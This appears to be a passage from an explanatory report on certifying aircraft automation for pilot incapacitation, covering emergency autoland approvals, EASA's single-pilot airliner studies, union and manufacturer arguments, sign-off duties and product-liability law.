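An emergency landing system that fails to land safely in one of 100 real emergencies may be good enough for a pilot who flies alone, but a false activation just above a runway could kill people on a normal flight. The part of the system that decides whether to take control therefore needs stricter design and testing than the part that chooses an airport.

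Where existing rules do not cover a new design, the authority can write a special condition. EASA's *AWO* (2021) proposed one for low-visibility approaches in small aeroplanes and gave the public three weeks to comment. An applicant for emergency autoland should look up the special conditions for an aircraft that already has it. These are normally listed in the aircraft's approval documents.

Regulators approved Garmin's system to a lower standard of reliability than they require for an airliner, and the King Air's flight manual allows its use only when the pilot is incapacitated. Regulators can also approve an aircraft before they approve this function. Pilatus began delivering the PC-12 Pro with the system installed in 2025, but the FAA and EASA did not clear the system for use until September 2026.

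Approval to fly with one pilot also comes with conditions. The HondaJet needs a working autopilot and two sets of checklists, according to *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025). Authorities can withdraw approval too. *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft* (Htin, 2026) reports that several older Cessna Citation jets have needed two pilots again since 29 September 2026.

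A military designer should check the airworthiness standards for any requirement on how the aircraft flies after the pilot ejects. In the United States, the designer should start with MIL-HDBK-516, the handbook of military airworthiness criteria, including its sections on escape systems, flight controls and system safety. NATO's STANAG 4671, written for large drones, is also worth reading because an empty fighter is in much the same position as a drone that has lost its link. If the applicable standard does not settle the matter, the designer should propose a requirement and get the authority's answer in writing.

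### The hardest case: an airliner with one pilot

A default behaviour would be hardest to approve if it had to replace the second pilot on an airliner. EASA requires two pilots at the controls of every commercial jet and every commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. According to Forbes' *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*, a Bosnian article, Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to look into flying with fewer pilots. The more modest proposal would let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies, and the more ambitious one would have a single pilot from take-off to landing.

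EASA commissioned a study from Dutch and German aerospace research centres. Its *Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) draws on published research, interviews, a pilot survey and two simulator experiments, one of which took place during EASA's September 2024 trials on an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich.

Detecting incapacitation was one of the main problems. In an experiment published in 1971, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues want a machine to do about as well, but found that current sensors are less accurate than a co-pilot, who can notice sweating or an illogical action and ask about it. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but if the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the average wait for the next check would be seven and a half minutes, five times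 the average in the 1971 experiment. Cargo flights have no cabin crew to make these checks.

The sleeping pilot may not be able to help at once, because people can remain groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking. After a sudden loss of pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper might have only 15 seconds to wake, understand the danger and put on a mask. The pilot at the controls may need the toilet while the other sleeps. The plan leaves that pilot alone for up to 150 minutes, and healthy pilots need the toilet, on average, a little more than two hours after their last visit.

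In the simulator, one pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport for a medical diversion, and the error was corrected only when the other pilot returned. Crews handled an engine fire as well after an interrupted rest as on a normal flight, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, which weakens this result.

EASA concluded that nobody can yet sufficiently demonstrate that the cruise proposal is as safe as flying with two pilots, at least in today's cockpits. This does not prove the proposal unsafe, and the manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to replace the second pilot. EASA's rulemaking now focuses on a "smart cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew. EASA wants evidence from normal two-pilot flights before it considers smaller crews. In June 2026, EASA and the FAA pledged to speed up the safe introduction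 of automated cockpit technology (FAA, 2026).

Flying with one pilot throughout would be harder still. The companion report by Rutten and colleagues concludes that the aircraft would have to be able to fly itself, because an incapacitation during take-off or landing leaves no time to hand over. The pilot would then be useful mainly for making decisions when something unforeseen happened, perhaps after hours with little to do.

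### What manufacturers and unions argue

Supporters point out that little happens in a long cruise and that cockpit crews have been shrinking for decades. In the 1950s an airliner might have carried a flight engineer, navigator and radio operator as well as its pilots. Smaller crews could save money and ease pilot shortages. Airbus also argues that they would reduce fatigue, according to *RCO Update* (Francis, 2025), an article from the pilots' union ALPA. Airbus's design aims include managing incapacitation and drowsiness, reducing workload and allowing a safe toilet break.

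Rutten and colleagues expected no savings from the cruise proposal unless regulators also let crews work longer hours. They could not tell whether pilots would be better rested.

The unions argue that two pilots catch each other's mistakes and that tired crews need better rest rules rather than smaller crews. ECA, the European pilots' association, adds that putting economic gains first tends to harm safety. ITF, the transport workers' federation, calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" in *Safety Starts With 2*. Because unions want to protect jobs and manufacturers want to sell aircraft, the evidence matters more than either side's slogans.

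Evidence of pilot fatigue supports both sides. In an ECA survey of 7,200 European pilots, 76.8 per cent reported at least one microsleep while operating an aircraft in the previous four weeks, according to AVweb's *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (2026). Tired pilots may have been more likely to answer, but even a much lower figure would be worrying. The survey suggests that pilots need more chances to sleep, as Airbus says, and that a pilot should not be left alone, as the unions say.

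American accident records from the 1980s support the unions' position. Rutten and colleagues cite 32 incapacitations on charter and similar flights. These led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. There were 51 incapacitations on scheduled airline flights, and the other pilot landed safely every time. Accident records may leave out charter flights that ended well, so the contrast is probably exaggerated. Still, 51 safe landings out of 51 show with 95 per cent confidence that a second pilot lands safely at least 94 per cent of the time.

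The strongest evidence for a second pilot concerns subtle incapacitation, which is milder than sudden collapse. Pilots in the study's survey reported noticing it in a colleague about twice in every 1,000 flight hours, or once in 50 ten-hour flights. The survey did not define subtle incapacitation, and the answers probably include tiredness. But sudden collapse is thousands of times rarer, so a monitor that detects only collapse would miss most of what a colleague notices.

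This frequency also makes EASA's approach practical. Ten airliners each flying 4,000 hours a year would produce about 80 such cases a year. Engineers could fit a monitor to those aircraft, keep both pilots, and count the cases it detects and its false alarms. At the American rate of one incapacitation or impairment in 1.7 million hours, the same aircraft would take more than 40 years to produce one case. On present evidence the unions are right to oppose smaller crews, but a good result from such a trial would weaken their claim that a second pilot is irreplaceable.

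### Who signs, and who has to know

The chief engineer for the whole aircraft should sign off on the default behaviour, because it involves the flight controls, engines, radios and navigation. The operator decides where the aircraft flies, so it should sign off too. Both should see the rejected options and any written objections. People on the ground don't sign off, so an authority independent of the project should review the flight paths on their behalf.

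The American military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires the appropriate official to accept a known risk before the system exposes anyone to it. The most serious risks go to the most senior officials. An unexamined default can bypass this procedure because nobody has identified a risk to accept.

Other people need to know how the aircraft will behave, though not always why.

| Who | What they need to know |
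|---|---|
| Pilots | The triggers and delays, how to cancel, and what the latest software changed |
| Controllers | The first manoeuvre, the wording of the messages, and which instructions the aircraft can follow |
| Air defence | The possible routes, and how to confirm that nobody is aboard |
| Rescuers | Where the position signal appears, how to shut the aircraft down, and any weapons, rockets or hazardous materials aboard |

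Public descriptions can be unreliable. IFATCA writes that an aircraft under Garmin's autoland can follow instructions from the collision-warning device TCAS, but other accounts say it does not. A controller cannot plan around contradictory descriptions, so the manufacturer should publish one dated description for each software version.

Advisers to SOLO, the European project on incapacitated crews, have not agreed who is responsible for keeping other aircraft clear while an aircraft lands itself. Airports also need to know, before the first emergency, when to close the runway. SOLO's researchers have considered closing it when the aircraft is 25 or 50 nautical miles away, which is about eight or 17 minutes before landing at an average of 180 knots.

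### Liability

The harm an empty jet causes can be foreseeable even if the manufacturer has no written record of where it chose to send the jet. Manufacturers may worry that such a record will be used against them in court. If it shows that they chose to send empty jets over a particular valley, a family living there can quote it.

American courts sometimes judge carelessness with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose with nobody aboard. An owner is careless if

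B < P·L,

where B is the cost of a precaution, P the chance of harm without it and L the size of the loss. The invented fleet in the audit had an expected 0.04 crashes into occupied buildings. If each killed three people, and a court valued each death at $14 million, the expected loss would be about $1.7 million. A simulator study and software change that halved the risk would be worth about $840,000. Refusing to spend $500,000 on them would look careless.

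New European product liability rules will cover products that enter the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, and a manufacturer can be liable for a defect introduced by its update. It may have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge available at the time. That defence would be hard to use if a week of simulator testing would have revealed the defect in the aircraft's default behaviour.

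Military contractors in the United States have a legal reason to write the choice down. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot argued that he drowned because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court held that a contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment matched them, and the contractor disclosed dangers it knew about and the government did not. A contractor would struggle to meet the first condition if the specifications didn't state what the jet should do when its pilot is no longer in control.
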